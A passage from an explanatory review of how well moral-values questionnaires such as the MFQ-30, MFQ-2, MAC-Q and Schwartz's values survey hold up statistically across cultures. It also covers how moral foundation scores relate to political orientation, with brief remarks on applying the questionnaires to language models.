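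Differences in the items may explain part of the disagreement. Atari and colleagues describe the study by Doğruyol and colleagues as using a 20-item form, but in other accounts it used the 15 relevance items of the full questionnaire. The difference matters because only the 20-item form mixes formats, and a mix of formats can itself push factor correlations above 1. In that form, two of the six item pairs within a foundation share a format, compared with eight of the 16 pairs between two foundations. A format effect therefore raises the correlations between foundations more than those within them.

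In an invented example, content alone makes items correlate at .15 within a foundation and .135 between foundations, so the true φ is .90. Sharing a format adds .15 to a pair's correlation. This raises the average correlation to .20 within foundations and .21 between them, giving a φ of roughly 1.05. With relevance items only, every pair shares a format, so the averages become .30 and .285, φ is .95, and the model runs. The foundations are equally distinct in both cases. The Oregon researchers tried to add method factors to account for format, but four items per foundation were too few to estimate them.

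The two teams also grouped countries differently. The Oregon team required the model to fit each country separately, whereas Doğruyol and colleagues compared two large blocs. Large samples give steadier estimates, but pooling countries can create correlations that exist in none of them. If two purity items are unrelated within each of two countries, and one country's average is a standard deviation higher on both, the items correlate at .20 in the pooled data. A purity factor can then appear because countries differ in purity, even if the items don't correlate within any country. The Oregon researchers standardized within countries to rule this out. Atari and colleagues object to the two blocs because societies differ from the United States by degrees.

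Finally, the teams drew their conclusions from different levels of invariance. Doğruyol and colleagues found the same factors in both blocs but different loadings, so their result supports only configural invariance. Both teams' results imply that researchers cannot validly compare national averages.

The Oregon researchers acknowledge that their samples were small, that everyone saw the items in the same order, and that their respondents were paid, whereas visitors to the developers' website came out of interest. But the same respondents had answered a questionnaire about general beliefs, the Social Axioms Survey, and its intended model ran in all but two countries. Poor data are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. An international team had developed that survey, while the MFQ-30 came from the United States.

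### Two closer comparisons

Comparisons can also be unreliable between groups that share a language and a country. The psychologist Don Davis and colleagues compared Black and White college students in the United States. The five-factor model fit poorly in their sample, which had more Black participants than earlier ones. When they tested each foundation separately, the loadings were equal in the two groups but the intercepts were not, so a gap between the groups' average scores might come from the items rather than from a difference in moral values.

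Iran and the United States differ more. In *Foundations of morality in Iran* (2020), a set of six studies with 1,945 participants, Atari, Graham and Dehghani tested a Persian translation of the MFQ-30. According to the summary in the later article by Atari and colleagues, invariance failed at every level, including the basic pattern of factors. The item on acts that are wrong because they are unnatural was hard to translate.

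In a network analysis of the same answers, care and fairness formed one cluster in the American data, and loyalty, authority and purity formed another that was disconnected from it. In the Iranian data, all five were densely linked. Interviews also turned up a set of values that the questionnaire doesn't cover, known in Persian as *qeirat*, roughly a duty to guard one's family and country. The Iranian work suggests treating it as an additional foundation.

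Despite these results, the MFQ-30 is still widely used. A researcher who compares a language model's MFQ-30 scores with the averages of several countries assumes that the items work the same way in each country, but they often don't, even when only people are compared.

### How the MFQ-2 came about

Atari and colleagues, who include Haidt and Graham from the original team, answered these problems with a new questionnaire. They wrote 116 candidate items and cut them down over four rounds of data collection:

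| Respondents | N | Items remaining |
|---|---|---|
| United States and India | 840 | 90 |
| United States, India and Iran | 971 | 71 |
| United States, Ecuador and China | 1,549 | 50 |
| 19 further nations | 3,902 | 36 |

The researchers chose Iran because the MFQ-30 had done so badly there, and Ecuador and China because both are culturally distant from the United States and from each other. In the last two rounds, the samples matched national demographics such as age and gender. In the final round, about 205 people from each of the 19 nations answered in one of six languages.

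The MFQ-2 has no relevance items. Atari and colleagues say they omitted them because such items had lowered internal consistency and because some researchers had used them without the judgment items. Respondents instead rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well).

They also split fairness into equality and proportionality. Critics had complained that the theory ignored concern about inequality, and other researchers had shown that people hold two kinds of beliefs about fair distribution. People high on equality want everyone to receive about the same, while people high on proportionality want rewards to match effort and merit. Someone can favour rewarding hard work and still want less inequality, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

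The data support separating equality from proportionality. Across the 19 nations, the two correlated at .21 on average, ranging from -.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. In a further sample of 1,410 people, mostly Americans, the correlation was .02.

In the same sample, neither of the two scales that replaced fairness correlated closely with the old fairness score. The correlation was .33 for equality and .20 for proportionality, compared with .45 for the new care score. This fits the earlier factor analyses, in which fairness items repeatedly grouped with care items. A person or language model with a high fairness score on the MFQ-30 may therefore score low on equality or proportionality.

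Loyalty and authority remain hard to tell apart. The new loyalty score correlated at .70 with the old loyalty score and at .67 with the old authority score. After the standard correction for measurement error, these figures rise to .83 and .81, so the new loyalty scale correlates almost as strongly with the old authority scale as with the old loyalty scale. In the round with the United States, Ecuador and China, a network analysis had already placed the loyalty and authority items in a single cluster.

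### The fit of the six-factor model

Atari and colleagues fitted their main model with exploratory structural equation modelling (ESEM), a compromise between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. The analyst specifies the number of factors and what each should represent, but every item may load on every factor. With 50 items, CFI was .958. They then dropped 14 items, mostly because they loaded on more than one factor, and CFI rose to .979 with an RMSEA of .024. Validation papers and reviews usually quote the .979 figure.

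That figure comes from the same 3,902 people whose answers had decided which items to drop, so it probably overstates the fit somewhat. It also comes from pooled data. When Atari and colleagues fitted what they call the same model with the 19 nations as separate groups, CFI was .896 and RMSEA .052. They describe this as a good fit and strong evidence for configural invariance. In their supplement, however, they count a CFI above .95 as good and above .90 as acceptable, and .896 is below both thresholds.

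The supplement also contains stricter tests, in which each item loads only on its own foundation:

| Model with six factors | Data | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-loadings allowed | All 19 nations pooled | .979 | .024 |
| "The same model" | 19 nations as separate groups | .896 | .052 |
| No cross-loadings | Three religious groups | .904 | .050 |
| No cross-loadings | Each nation on its own | .79 to .91 | .06 to .07 |
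| No cross-loadings, 21 correlated errors added | Each nation on its own | .84 to .92 | .05 to .07 |

The figure of .896 almost certainly comes from a model that kept cross-loadings. When a multigroup model places no equality constraints on the groups, its χ² is the sum of the groups' separate χ² values. For the strict model, the 19 national values add up to 19,622 on 11,001 degrees of freedom. This implies an RMSEA of about .062 and, given the national CFIs, an overall CFI of about .86. The reported values are better than that, so they must come from a less strict model.

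If so, the drop from .979 to .896 has little to do with cross-loadings. The pooled analysis fits one set of correlations, which partly reflects differences between countries, such as Egypt and Japan. The multigroup analysis fits 19 sets, which are noisier because each comes from about 205 people. The strict model shows a similar effect, with a CFI of .904 across three large religious groups and about .86 across 19 nations. Part of the contrast between the results of the Oregon team and those of Doğruyol and colleagues may have the same cause.

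Weak correlations explain a low CFI less convincingly for the MFQ-2 than for the MFQ-30. The national figures imply an overall null-model RMSEA of about .158, which is at Kenny's threshold, compared with .133 in the British MFQ-30 data. The MFQ-2 is still an improvement. Its strict six-factor model had a CFI below .80 in only one of the 19 nations (Argentina, at .79), while five-factor models of the full MFQ-30 mostly had CFIs between .68 and .85.

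The individual loadings show where the remaining trouble lies. Four of the 36 items load more strongly on another factor than on their own, and in all four cases the other factor is authority:

| Item, in short | Intended foundation | Loading there | Loading on authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body is like a temple that houses something sacred | Purity | .21 | .37 |
| A sports team's strength comes from its members' loyalty | Loyalty | .10 | .36 |
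| It is good when people's merits are recognized | Proportionality | .27 | .40 |
| People should be proud when someone from their community wins | Loyalty | .27 | .28 |

Atari and colleagues acknowledge that some purity items load weakly and note that this can happen in this kind of model. They kept some items for breadth, since six items with the same meaning would give a cleaner factor but cover less of the foundation.

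Loyalty has the most visible problem. Its three strongest items, with loadings from .70 to .83, are about loyalty to one's country or defending it. The other three are about a team or a community, and none loads above .37. Atari and colleagues searched for pairs of items whose errors should correlate and added 21, nine of which were pairs of loyalty items. In an earlier round, the items on loyalty to family had loaded more strongly on the authority factor than on the loyalty factor, and none of them is in the final questionnaire. The MFQ-2 loyalty score therefore largely measures patriotism.

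### Agreement with everything

Removing the relevance format does not remove response habits such as acquiescence, and the MFQ-2, like the MFQ-30, has no reverse-scored items that could reveal them. The original pool included some, such as one about liking people who have little respect for authority, but none passed the first round of item selection.

Correlations in the supplement suggest why. Among Americans, agreement with that item correlated at -.41 with the old authority score, and a reversed item should correlate negatively. Among Indians, the correlation was -.01. The corresponding figures were -.50 and .03 for the item on rebelling against authorities, and -.29 and .06 for an item denying that the human body is sacred. A general tendency to agree would have this effect, because it raises answers to both the reversed items and the old questionnaire, which offsets the negative correlation.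 Misreading negative wording could also produce it. Dropping the reversed items made the scales more consistent but left no way to measure a tendency to agree.

The final questionnaire shows similar signs. In the mostly American sample, people with higher purity scores also reported more psychopathic traits (r = .43), as did people with higher equality scores (.32). Both results are hard to explain if the scales measure only moral concern. Atari and colleagues predicted 18 correlations between the foundations and other scales, and 17 came out as expected. The MFQ-2 also explained 37% of the variance in 30 outside measures, compared with 30% for the MFQ-30. However, many of those measures also consist of statements to agree with, so shared response habits may account for part of both figures.

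Tests of invariance can't fully detect such habits either. If people in one country give higher answers to every item, in proportion to the item's loading, this appears in the statistical model as a higher level of the factor. Egypt had the highest average of the 19 nations on five of the six foundations, and Japan had the lowest on five. Egyptians may care more than Japanese people about nearly all moral concerns, or they may use the upper end of the scale more freely. A language model that tends to agree with any statement would score more like the Egyptian sample, regardless of its values.

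### Comparing nations with the MFQ-2

Intercepts are unlikely to be exactly equal across 19 nations, so Atari and colleagues used a method called alignment. It estimates the loadings and intercepts for each nation, then searches for the solution in which most are nearly equal and only a few differ substantially. Under a common guideline, researchers can compare averages if no more than 25% of the parameters differ.

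The loadings were almost all equal. The share of intercepts that differed was 5.3% for care, 11.4% for proportionality, 16.7% for authority, 21.9% for equality, 24.6% for loyalty and 39.5% for purity. Purity is clearly over the limit, and loyalty is just within it. Each foundation has 114 intercepts (six items in 19 nations), and loyalty would have exceeded the limit if 29 had differed instead of 28.

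Atari and colleagues advise caution with purity and trace the problem mostly to Argentina and Chile. By their own count, though, these two countries account for only 10 of the 45 purity intercepts that differed, the same number as the temple item. Purity is the scale least suited to measuring cultural differences, but it showed the largest one in the study. It was the foundation most strongly related to cultural distance from the United States (r = .43, against .15 to .25 for the others).

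The religious comparison has a similar weakness. Muslims scored higher than Christians and nonreligious people on all six foundations, averaging 3.94 on purity, compared with 2.45 for nonreligious people. But model fit (CFI) fell by .018 when Atari and colleagues required equal intercepts across the three groups, and many researchers treat a drop of more than .010 as evidence against invariance. Atari and colleagues urge caution about religious differences in their supplement.

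### Independent validations

Few independent teams have tested the MFQ-2, though researchers have already begun using it on language models. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, summarize two earlier tests. One, with British and American respondents, supported the six foundations but split loyalty into a group factor and a nation factor. This split matches the loadings in the original data and the separation of country from clan that Zakharin and Bates had found in the MFQ-30. The other test supported all six factors in a sample of 1,099 people in Turkey, and the researchers also used those answers to compare moral foundations theory with a rival.

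Wild and colleagues themselves reanalysed answers from 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana, who had completed the questionnaire in English. They fitted four models:

| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Six correlated factors | .980 | .043 |
| Six factors under individualizing and binding | .978 | .044 |
| Two factors | .958 | .060 |
| One factor | .956 | .062 |

The six-factor model appears to fit very well, and better than the other three, but a single factor for all 36 items also passes the usual .95 cut-off. That cut-off comes from simulations with a different estimator from the one Wild and colleagues used, which treats the answers as ordered categories. The CFI of .980 therefore isn't comparable with the .79 to .91 from the 19 nations, and is little evidence of whether the MFQ-2 works better in Ghana than elsewhere. The scales were also less reliable in Ghana, with alphas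 of .58 for purity, .66 for proportionality and .67 for equality. Purity's alpha had already been below .70 in seven of the 19 nations.

Wild and colleagues found strict invariance between women and men, so researchers can compare the two groups' averages in this sample. Women scored slightly higher on care and purity.

Wild and colleagues focused mainly on the two broad groups of foundations. In the MFQ-2, care and equality count as individualizing, and the other four foundations, including proportionality, count as binding. In Ghana the two broad factors correlated at .97, which made them nearly indistinguishable. Five of the six foundations loaded above .90 on their broad factor, but equality loaded at only .41. The individualizing score, which is the average of care and equality, had an alpha of .40. If the Ghanaian answers divide into two groups at all, one is equality and the other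 is the remaining five foundations.

The 19-nation data support the same conclusion. Atari and colleagues used a network method to count the broad dimensions among the six foundation scores and found only one in 16 of the nations. Ireland and New Zealand had the expected two, with care and equality in one and the other four foundations in the other. Peru also had two, but equality was grouped with purity. The American data had shown the expected division with both questionnaires.

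Individualizing and binding scores summarize a pattern that holds in a few countries, most of them English-speaking. Atari and colleagues advise anyone who uses these composite scores to consider the respondents' culture. It is unclear which culture to consider for a language model trained on text from many countries.

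## Other moral instruments and whether they find the same dimensions

Psychologists have several alternatives to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, but their dimensions have little in common beyond a broad contrast between concern for individuals and concern for groups and traditions, and even that contrast is missing in some samples. If these instruments yielded the same dimensions as the questionnaire, its poor fit would matter less, because its items might be badly written but researchers could measure the same foundations in another way.

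| Instrument | What respondents rate | Proposed dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Vignettes | How wrong a described act is | The five original foundations, with care subdivided, plus liberty |
| Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale | How much money they would need to commit an act | The five original foundations |
| Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire | Relevance of considerations and agreement with statements | Family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness, property |
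| Portrait Values Questionnaire | How similar they are to a described person | Ten values arranged in a circle |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Agreement with statements | Impartial beneficence and instrumental harm |

Two instruments can use the same names for their dimensions and still measure different things. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test for this. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method.

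### Judging specific acts

Someone may rate loyalty as highly relevant to morality and still judge disloyal people leniently. In the Moral Foundations Vignettes, published in 2015, respondents therefore rate specific acts from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Each of the 132 vignettes is a sentence of 14 to 17 words, such as one about a girl who laughs at another student for forgetting her lines in a school play. Some vignettes describe behaviour that is merely odd, such as drinking coffee with a spoon.

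The developers first asked people to choose the main reason why each act was wrong. They kept a vignette only if at least 60% chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20% chose any other. They then analysed ratings from 416 people. Parallel analysis suggested nine factors, of which seven were interpretable: emotional harm, physical harm (mainly to animals), fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. The loyalty and authority vignettes formed separate factors, although loyalty and authority scores on the MFQ-30 are hard to tell apart.

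A confirmatory model with eight factors had an RMSEA of .047, which indicates a good fit. But the model had 260 free parameters and only 1.6 respondents per parameter, far below Kenny's guideline of five.

The factors are also distinct partly because the developers designed them to be. They avoided harm within a hierarchy because test respondents had classified it under authority or liberty. They left inequality out of fairness, which covers cheating and free riding and so is closer to the MFQ-2's proportionality. The liberty factor mostly reflects coercion by parents, husbands and boyfriends. The ratings show that people distinguish between violations chosen to be unlike each other, but everyday wrongs often involve several foundations at once. For example, three of the fairness vignettes that loaded on authority were about children or students deceiving an authority figure.

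Still, the vignettes provide the best evidence of agreement with the MFQ-30. When the developers predicted each vignette factor from all five MFQ-30 scores, the matching score was always the strongest predictor, with standardized coefficients from .24 to .47. *Translation and validation of the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFVs)* (Marques, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) adapted the vignettes into Portuguese and found a factor structure similar to the original among 494 Brazilians. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* reports vignette ratings from 21 language models.

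### Violations for money

Graham, Haidt and Nosek's Sacredness Scale has 20 items, four per foundation. Respondents say how much someone would have to pay them to do something such as kick a dog in the head, hard. The options start at doing it for free, rise in powers of ten to a million, and end with never doing it for any amount.

Ann De Buck and Lieven Pauwels, in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave Dutch translations of this scale and the 20-item MFQ to 1,496 students in Ghent. They fitted the same models to both:

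| Model | MFQ, 20 items: CFI | MFQ, 20 items: RMSEA | Sacredness scale: CFI | Sacredness scale: RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | .52 | .105 | .90 | .07 |
| Two factors (individualizing, binding) | .65 | .090 | .93 | .06 |
| Three factors (Shweder's ethics) | .72 | .081 | .93 | .06 |
| Five factors | Did not converge | Did not converge | .94 | .06 |

The five-factor model of the MFQ failed because fairness and purity correlated too highly, which is odd because the theory puts them in different groups. The sacredness scale with five factors came close to the usual cut-offs for model fit. De Buck and Pauwels conclude that it is the better instrument and advise against using the 20-item MFQ.

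But a single factor already fits the sacredness scale fairly well, and in the three-factor version the factors correlated at between .71 and .84. The alphas also support a single factor. If the items have equal variances, the alpha of .53 for the four purity items implies an average correlation of about .22 between them, and the alpha of .86 for the whole 20-item scale implies an average of about .24. The purity items therefore have no more in common with each other than with the rest of the scale.

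The two instruments also fail Campbell and Fiske's test. Correlations between matching factors were .40 for care and fairness, .32 for loyalty and authority, and .50 for purity, even after the model corrected for measurement error. Within the sacredness scale, the care and fairness factor correlated at .84 with the loyalty and authority factor. In this sample, someone's price for harming others predicted their price for betraying a group better than it predicted their care and fairness answers on the MFQ. The vignettes' developers had also found a weak match between the two instruments, with only three of the five MFQ-30 scores significantly predicting their counterparts on the sacredness scale.

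De Buck and Pauwels suggest that the high correlations arise because the items are provocative and people resist doing taboo things for money in general. Differences in how much people need money could have the same effect. Either explanation would make the scale hard to interpret for a language model, which has no use for money. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, lists the vignettes, both versions of the MFQ and a dictionary of moral words as the main instruments for assessing models' morality, but not this scale.

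### Morality as cooperation

Moral foundations theorists compiled their list from anthropology and evolutionary psychology. Curry and colleagues derive theirs from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's outcome depends on what others do. Everyone can gain by cooperating in several kinds of these situations, each with its own solution. Relatives can help each other, groups can coordinate, and people can trade favours. Rivals can settle a conflict without a damaging fight if the stronger shows strength and the weaker defers, if they divide the resource, or if they leave it with whoever already has it. According to the theory, people regard these solutions as morally good, which gives the seven domains in the first table.

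Curry and colleagues deliberately left care and purity out of their questionnaire. They argue that harm has no moral meaning apart from its context, since people condemn murder but accept self-defence. They also argue that avoiding contamination is a moral matter only when it affects others, so people have a duty to cover their mouths when they cough but not to avoid rotten fruit on a tree. *What’s Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, in Behavioral Scientist, criticises that theory for having no separate foundations for family, reciprocity, competitive altruism or property.

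The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire (MAC-Q) has 21 relevance items and 21 judgment items, with three of each for each of its seven domains. Curry and colleagues selected them from a pool of 154 items that they had given to 1,392 British adults, partly by how strongly each item correlated with others in its domain. Exploratory analysis of the selected items gave the expected seven factors for both relevance and judgment. The same answers had guided the selection, so the answers of 469 Americans who took the finished questionnaire are a better test. Their relevance answers again gave seven factors, but their judgment answers gave five, because group loyalty merged with reciprocity and heroism merged with deference.

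In both countries, the seven-factor model had an acceptable CFI (above .90) for the relevance half but not for the judgment half. The two halves also didn't always measure the same thing, since relevance and judgment scores for fairness and property were not even moderately correlated.

*Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* found good fit for the relevance half among 445 people, but not for the judgment half or the full questionnaire. *Cross-Cultural Validation of the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire in Brazil*, with 223 respondents, found good fit for the relevance half and invariance with the American sample. By contrast, an Italian study of 693 people supported seven factors in both halves.

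This is a better record than the MFQ-30's, but the comparison is not quite fair. Three items that restate one idea easily form a factor, whereas the MFQ's developers deliberately chose varied items. As with the MFQ-30, dropping the judgment half hides format effects without removing them. The domains may also share a broader dimension. *Predicting attitudinal and behavioral responses to COVID-19 pandemic using machine learning* used one relevance item per domain and fitted a single general factor with a CFI of .991. It reached that fit by dropping fairness and property and adding two correlated errors, which left only three degrees of freedom, so the good fit is weak evidence.

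Neither theory's list of moral domains covers everything on the other's, and each questionnaire did better on a subject that the other largely leaves out. In the American sample, the MAC-Q's judgment scales explained 44% of the variance in a separate measure of family values, against 29% for the MFQ's. The MFQ's relevance scales explained 37% of the variance in how much people valued being devout, against 17% for the MAC-Q's. Purity is also a problem for the cooperation theory. British respondents rated purity considerations about as relevant as loyalty considerations (3.80 and 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 6), and Curry and colleagues acknowledge that this appears to contradict their prediction.

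### The MFQ-2 against the MAC-Q in Turkey

The Turkish team that tested the MFQ-2 also gave its 1,099 respondents the relevance half of the MAC-Q. Both questionnaires fit very well when cross-loadings were allowed. The MFQ-2's six foundations had a CFI of .990 and an RMSEA of .030, and the MAC-Q's seven domains had a CFI of .997 and an RMSEA of .026. Without cross-loadings, the MFQ-2's RMSEA rose to .073. Five of its 36 items loaded more strongly on another foundation than on their own.

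The figures don't show which questionnaire has the better structure, because the team used a different estimator for each and compared statements about oneself with relevance ratings. As planned in advance, the team also excluded 118 people with unusual combinations of MFQ-2 answers, which probably improved the MFQ-2's fit.

The individualizing and binding factors were again almost indistinguishable, with correlations between .87 and an impossible 1.30, depending on the model. The team settled on one general factor above the six foundations. When it sorted respondents into clusters, one group scored high on every foundation and another scored low on all of them, a split that acquiescence alone could produce.

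On average, the MFQ-2 explained 12% of the variance in eight other measures, including religiosity, political ideology and reasoning tests, while the MAC-Q explained 5%. Two of the eight were questionnaires on discomfort with uncertainty and on seeing life as a zero-sum game, where one person's gain is another's loss. All six MFQ-2 foundations correlated with both, at .26 to .44. However, respondents answered the uncertainty questionnaire on the same kind of five-point scale as the MFQ-2, so shared response habits may have given the MFQ-2 an advantage.

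The MAC-Q predicted behaviour in two economic games better than the MFQ-2 did. In one, people decided how much money to put into a common pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. In the other, they decided how much to give to another person. The total MAC-Q score correlated at .22 with contributions to the pool and at .15 with giving. The total MFQ-2 score correlated at .06 with contributions. The largest of these correlations accounts for only about 5% of the differences in contributions. The stakes were also low, because the team carried out the decisions of only two participants, drawn by lottery.

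### Values arranged in a circle

Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire covers values in general, including some that few people would call moral, such as pleasure and power. Respondents read short descriptions of a person, for example someone who thinks everyone should be treated equally, and rate how similar they are to that person. The classic version measures ten values: universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction.

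Schwartz arranges these in a circle, with values that have compatible aims next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. One axis contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other contrasts self-enhancement with self-transcendence, which means concern for the welfare of others.

Schwartz's circle of values is hard to test with ordinary confirmatory factor analysis. Suppose the correlation between two items is .40 times the cosine of the angle between them, and each value covers 36 degrees. Two universalism items at opposite edges of their sector would correlate at .40 × cos 36°, or .32, while a universalism item near the border with benevolence would correlate at almost .40 with a benevolence item 4 degrees away. A model in which each item loads only on its own value can't reproduce this pattern. Even if the data fit the circle perfectly, the factors for neighbouring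 values would correlate at about .81. Schwartz's theory predicts such a high correlation, which in moral foundations theory would be a reason to doubt that two foundations are distinct.

Much of the support for the circle therefore comes from multidimensional scaling, which places more highly correlated items closer together on a map. The analyst then looks for regions that match the values. This test is looser because the analyst has some freedom in drawing the regions' borders.

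Confirmatory tests have been less favourable. In 2008, Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz analysed responses to a 21-item version from 20 European countries. They had to merge three pairs of neighbouring values, leaving seven factors. Loadings were comparable across the countries, but intercepts were not. Willem Saris and Desirée Knoppen objected in 2009 that particular items caused the problem and that merging the values lost real distinctions. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues instead divided the circle into 19 narrower values, on the view that it is a continuum that researchers can partition more or less finely, which makes the number of values partly a matter of convenience.

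Schwartz also advises researchers to subtract each person's average answer across all the items. This removes acquiescence but creates negative correlations. Ten scores with equal variances that must sum to zero correlate at -.11 on average, even if no two values conflict. Researchers who give the questionnaire to language models face the same choice between raw and centred scores.

Schwartz's values overlap broadly with the moral foundations. Curry and colleagues included items from an earlier Schwartz questionnaire in their American study. Valuing conformity correlated at .46 to .50 with the relevance scores for loyalty, authority and purity, but at only .35 with care and .27 with fairness. Valuing social justice correlated at .44 with care and .46 with fairness, and at .22 to .27 with the other three. These two values distinguish the individualizing foundations from the binding ones, but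 hardly distinguish the foundations within each group. The agreement isn't fully independent, because the MFQ's developers had screened its items for their correlations with Schwartz's.

### Two parts of utilitarianism

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues published in 2018, divides morality into different dimensions. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, counting each person equally. Five of the scale's nine items measure impartial beneficence, the willingness to make large sacrifices for strangers. The other four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt someone for a greater good. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7.

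A consistent utilitarian would accept both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, but Kahane and colleagues found that the two were largely separate factors among ordinary people. People who scored higher on impartial beneficence tended to have more empathic concern, while those who scored higher on instrumental harm tended to have less empathic concern and to report more psychopathic traits.

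A care score on the MFQ-30 can't separate impartial beneficence from instrumental harm. Someone who would give a kidney to a stranger but would also kill one person to save five loses points on the item that rules out all killing, although both choices come from the same concern for the number of lives saved. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave both instruments to nine language models in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. Most scored high on impartial beneficence and low on instrumental harm.

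### The theory that all moral judgment concerns harm

Kurt Gray and colleagues argue that moral judgment rests on perceived harm rather than on several separate foundations. In their theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act as immoral to the extent that they see an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim, so people who disagree about who can be a victim will disagree about what is wrong. In Curry and colleagues' summary of the theory, loyalty or purity violations may be different "genres" of harm, but the same general mental process handles them all.

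The main evidence concerns acts that researchers designed to be harmless but disgusting or disrespectful. In five experiments published in 2014, Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward found that people still tended to see victims in such acts. People did so even under time pressure, which suggests that they were not inventing victims afterwards to justify their judgments.

Moral foundations theorists reply that many people still condemn such acts after agreeing that nobody was hurt. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that something other than harm drives the judgment. However, Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many apparently dumbfounded people had never believed the act was harmless. Moral foundations theorists also object that the concept of harm becomes too broad. If it includes damage to a soul, a nation or the social order, almost any moral judgment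 fits a harm-based theory, and researchers still need to distinguish these kinds of harm to explain why people disagree. The foundations would remain useful as descriptions even if a single process produced them all. Graham and colleagues made a similar pragmatic case for several foundations in 2013.

Factor analysis can't settle this dispute, because it measures how people differ, which is weak evidence about the process they share. If everyone judged by perceived harm, but only some people saw a nation or God as a possible victim, their answers would still split into several factors. A single factor could also come from a general habit of agreeing or of calling things wrong. The classification task for the vignettes doesn't settle the dispute either, since respondents could give only one main reason. Someone who called an act degrading might also have thought that it hurt somebody.

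The dispute affects how to interpret a low purity score. In moral foundations theory, a low score means that the person or language model gives little weight to purity. In Gray's theory, they may care about harm as much as anyone but see no victim in purity violations.

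## Evidence on how moral foundation scores relate to political orientation

In most samples, conservatives score higher than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, and somewhat lower on care and fairness. AI researchers who attach political labels to a model's profile rely on this pattern. But the correlations are modest and are close to zero in some groups, and researchers disagree about whether people's moral concerns shape their politics or the other way round.

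Graham and colleagues reported in 2009 that conservatives weighted the five moral foundations more evenly than liberals did, as they had predicted. The pattern appeared consistently across four studies. The first three used relevance ratings, responses to moral statements, and the prices people set for violating each foundation. In the fourth, the researchers counted moral words in sermons from liberal and conservative churches.

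The wording of the items partly determines how even a profile looks. If the purity items described worse violations, everyone's purity score would rise, and liberals' profiles would look more even. Wording has less effect on the correlation between each score and political orientation, because an item that is easier to endorse tends to raise the scores of both liberals and conservatives.

### The size of the correlation and how much it varies

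The largest review, *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021), combined 605 effect sizes from 89 samples of people who had answered the MFQ and placed themselves on a political scale. It found the same basic differences between liberals and conservatives as earlier work. However, 192,870 of the roughly 227,000 respondents came from YourMorals.org, the questionnaire developers' website, where correlations were larger than among the other 33,804. Visitors to the site had chosen to take part, and many were unusually interested in politics. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas adds that liberals and conservatives who care less about politics have more similar moral scores.

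Most of the samples with a known country came from the United States. Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, therefore pooled 175 samples from elsewhere, with 96,851 people, and found effect sizes much like those in the earlier review:

| Foundation | Pooled correlation with conservatism | Expected range across populations |
|---|---|---|
| Care | -.15 | -.41 to .12 |
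| Fairness | -.24 | -.51 to .06 |
| Loyalty | .28 | .00 to .52 |
| Authority | .39 | .08 to .63 |
| Purity | .36 | .06 to .61 |

The last column shows the range in which the true correlation should lie for about 95% of comparable populations, calculated from the between-sample variance that Castilla-Estévez reports. The pooled averages are precise, but they are a poor guide to the correlation in any one population, and for care even its direction is uncertain.

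Some of this variation comes from culture. Kivikangas and colleagues found larger political differences in the United States and New Zealand than in the European countries they covered. In Castilla-Estévez's analysis, fairness and authority were more strongly linked to politics in countries with more individualistic or egalitarian values, and purity was less strongly linked to politics in more traditional countries. No cultural measure explained the variation for care or loyalty. Correlations were also weaker in samples that leaned conservative on average.

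The two reviews differ on whether the labels used for political orientation matter. Kivikangas and colleagues found that the liberal-conservative scale was more closely tied to the binding foundations, and the left-right scale to care and fairness. Castilla-Estévez found no significant difference between the labels.

Outside the United States, studies that used the MFQ-30 found stronger correlations than those that used a shorter form, the vignettes or the sacredness scale. After adjustment for other differences between the samples, the gap was about .12 for loyalty, .17 for authority and .20 for purity. The MFQ-30's greater length explains only a little of this. If six items have a reliability of .65, four similar items have a reliability of about .55, and switching from four to six would raise a correlation of .33 only to about .36. The gap may also arise because some MFQ-30 items overlap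 with political opinions. The left-right "tilt" factor in the thirteen-factor model may reflect the same overlap.

According to Zakharin and Bates, the 2021 review found correlations with political orientation close to zero for all five foundations in Black samples, so a Black American's authority score barely predicts whether that person identifies as conservative. In his account for SPSP, Kivikangas reports no moral differences between liberals and conservatives among Black and Hispanic respondents with little interest in politics. Moral concerns may have less to do with politics in these groups. The words "liberal" and "conservative" could also mean something different to them, or the MFQ items could work differently, as Davis and colleagues found when they compared Black and White students.

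### Which comes first

Moral foundations theorists usually assume that moral intuitions come first and political views grow out of them. The correlation between foundation scores and political orientation would look the same if people adopted the morals of their political side, or if some other trait shaped both. One candidate is the need for closure, a dislike of uncertainty that other researchers have proposed as a basis for the foundations.

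In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017), Kevin Smith, John Alford and colleagues tested three predictions they derived from moral foundations theory. If innate foundations underlie ideology, people's scores should be fairly stable, changes in the scores should predict later changes in political attitudes, and the scores should be partly heritable. The data came from Australian twins who answered moral questions around 2008 and again around 2010. Their scores changed substantially, those changes were weak predictors of changes in political attitudes, and the study found little sign that the scores were heritable.

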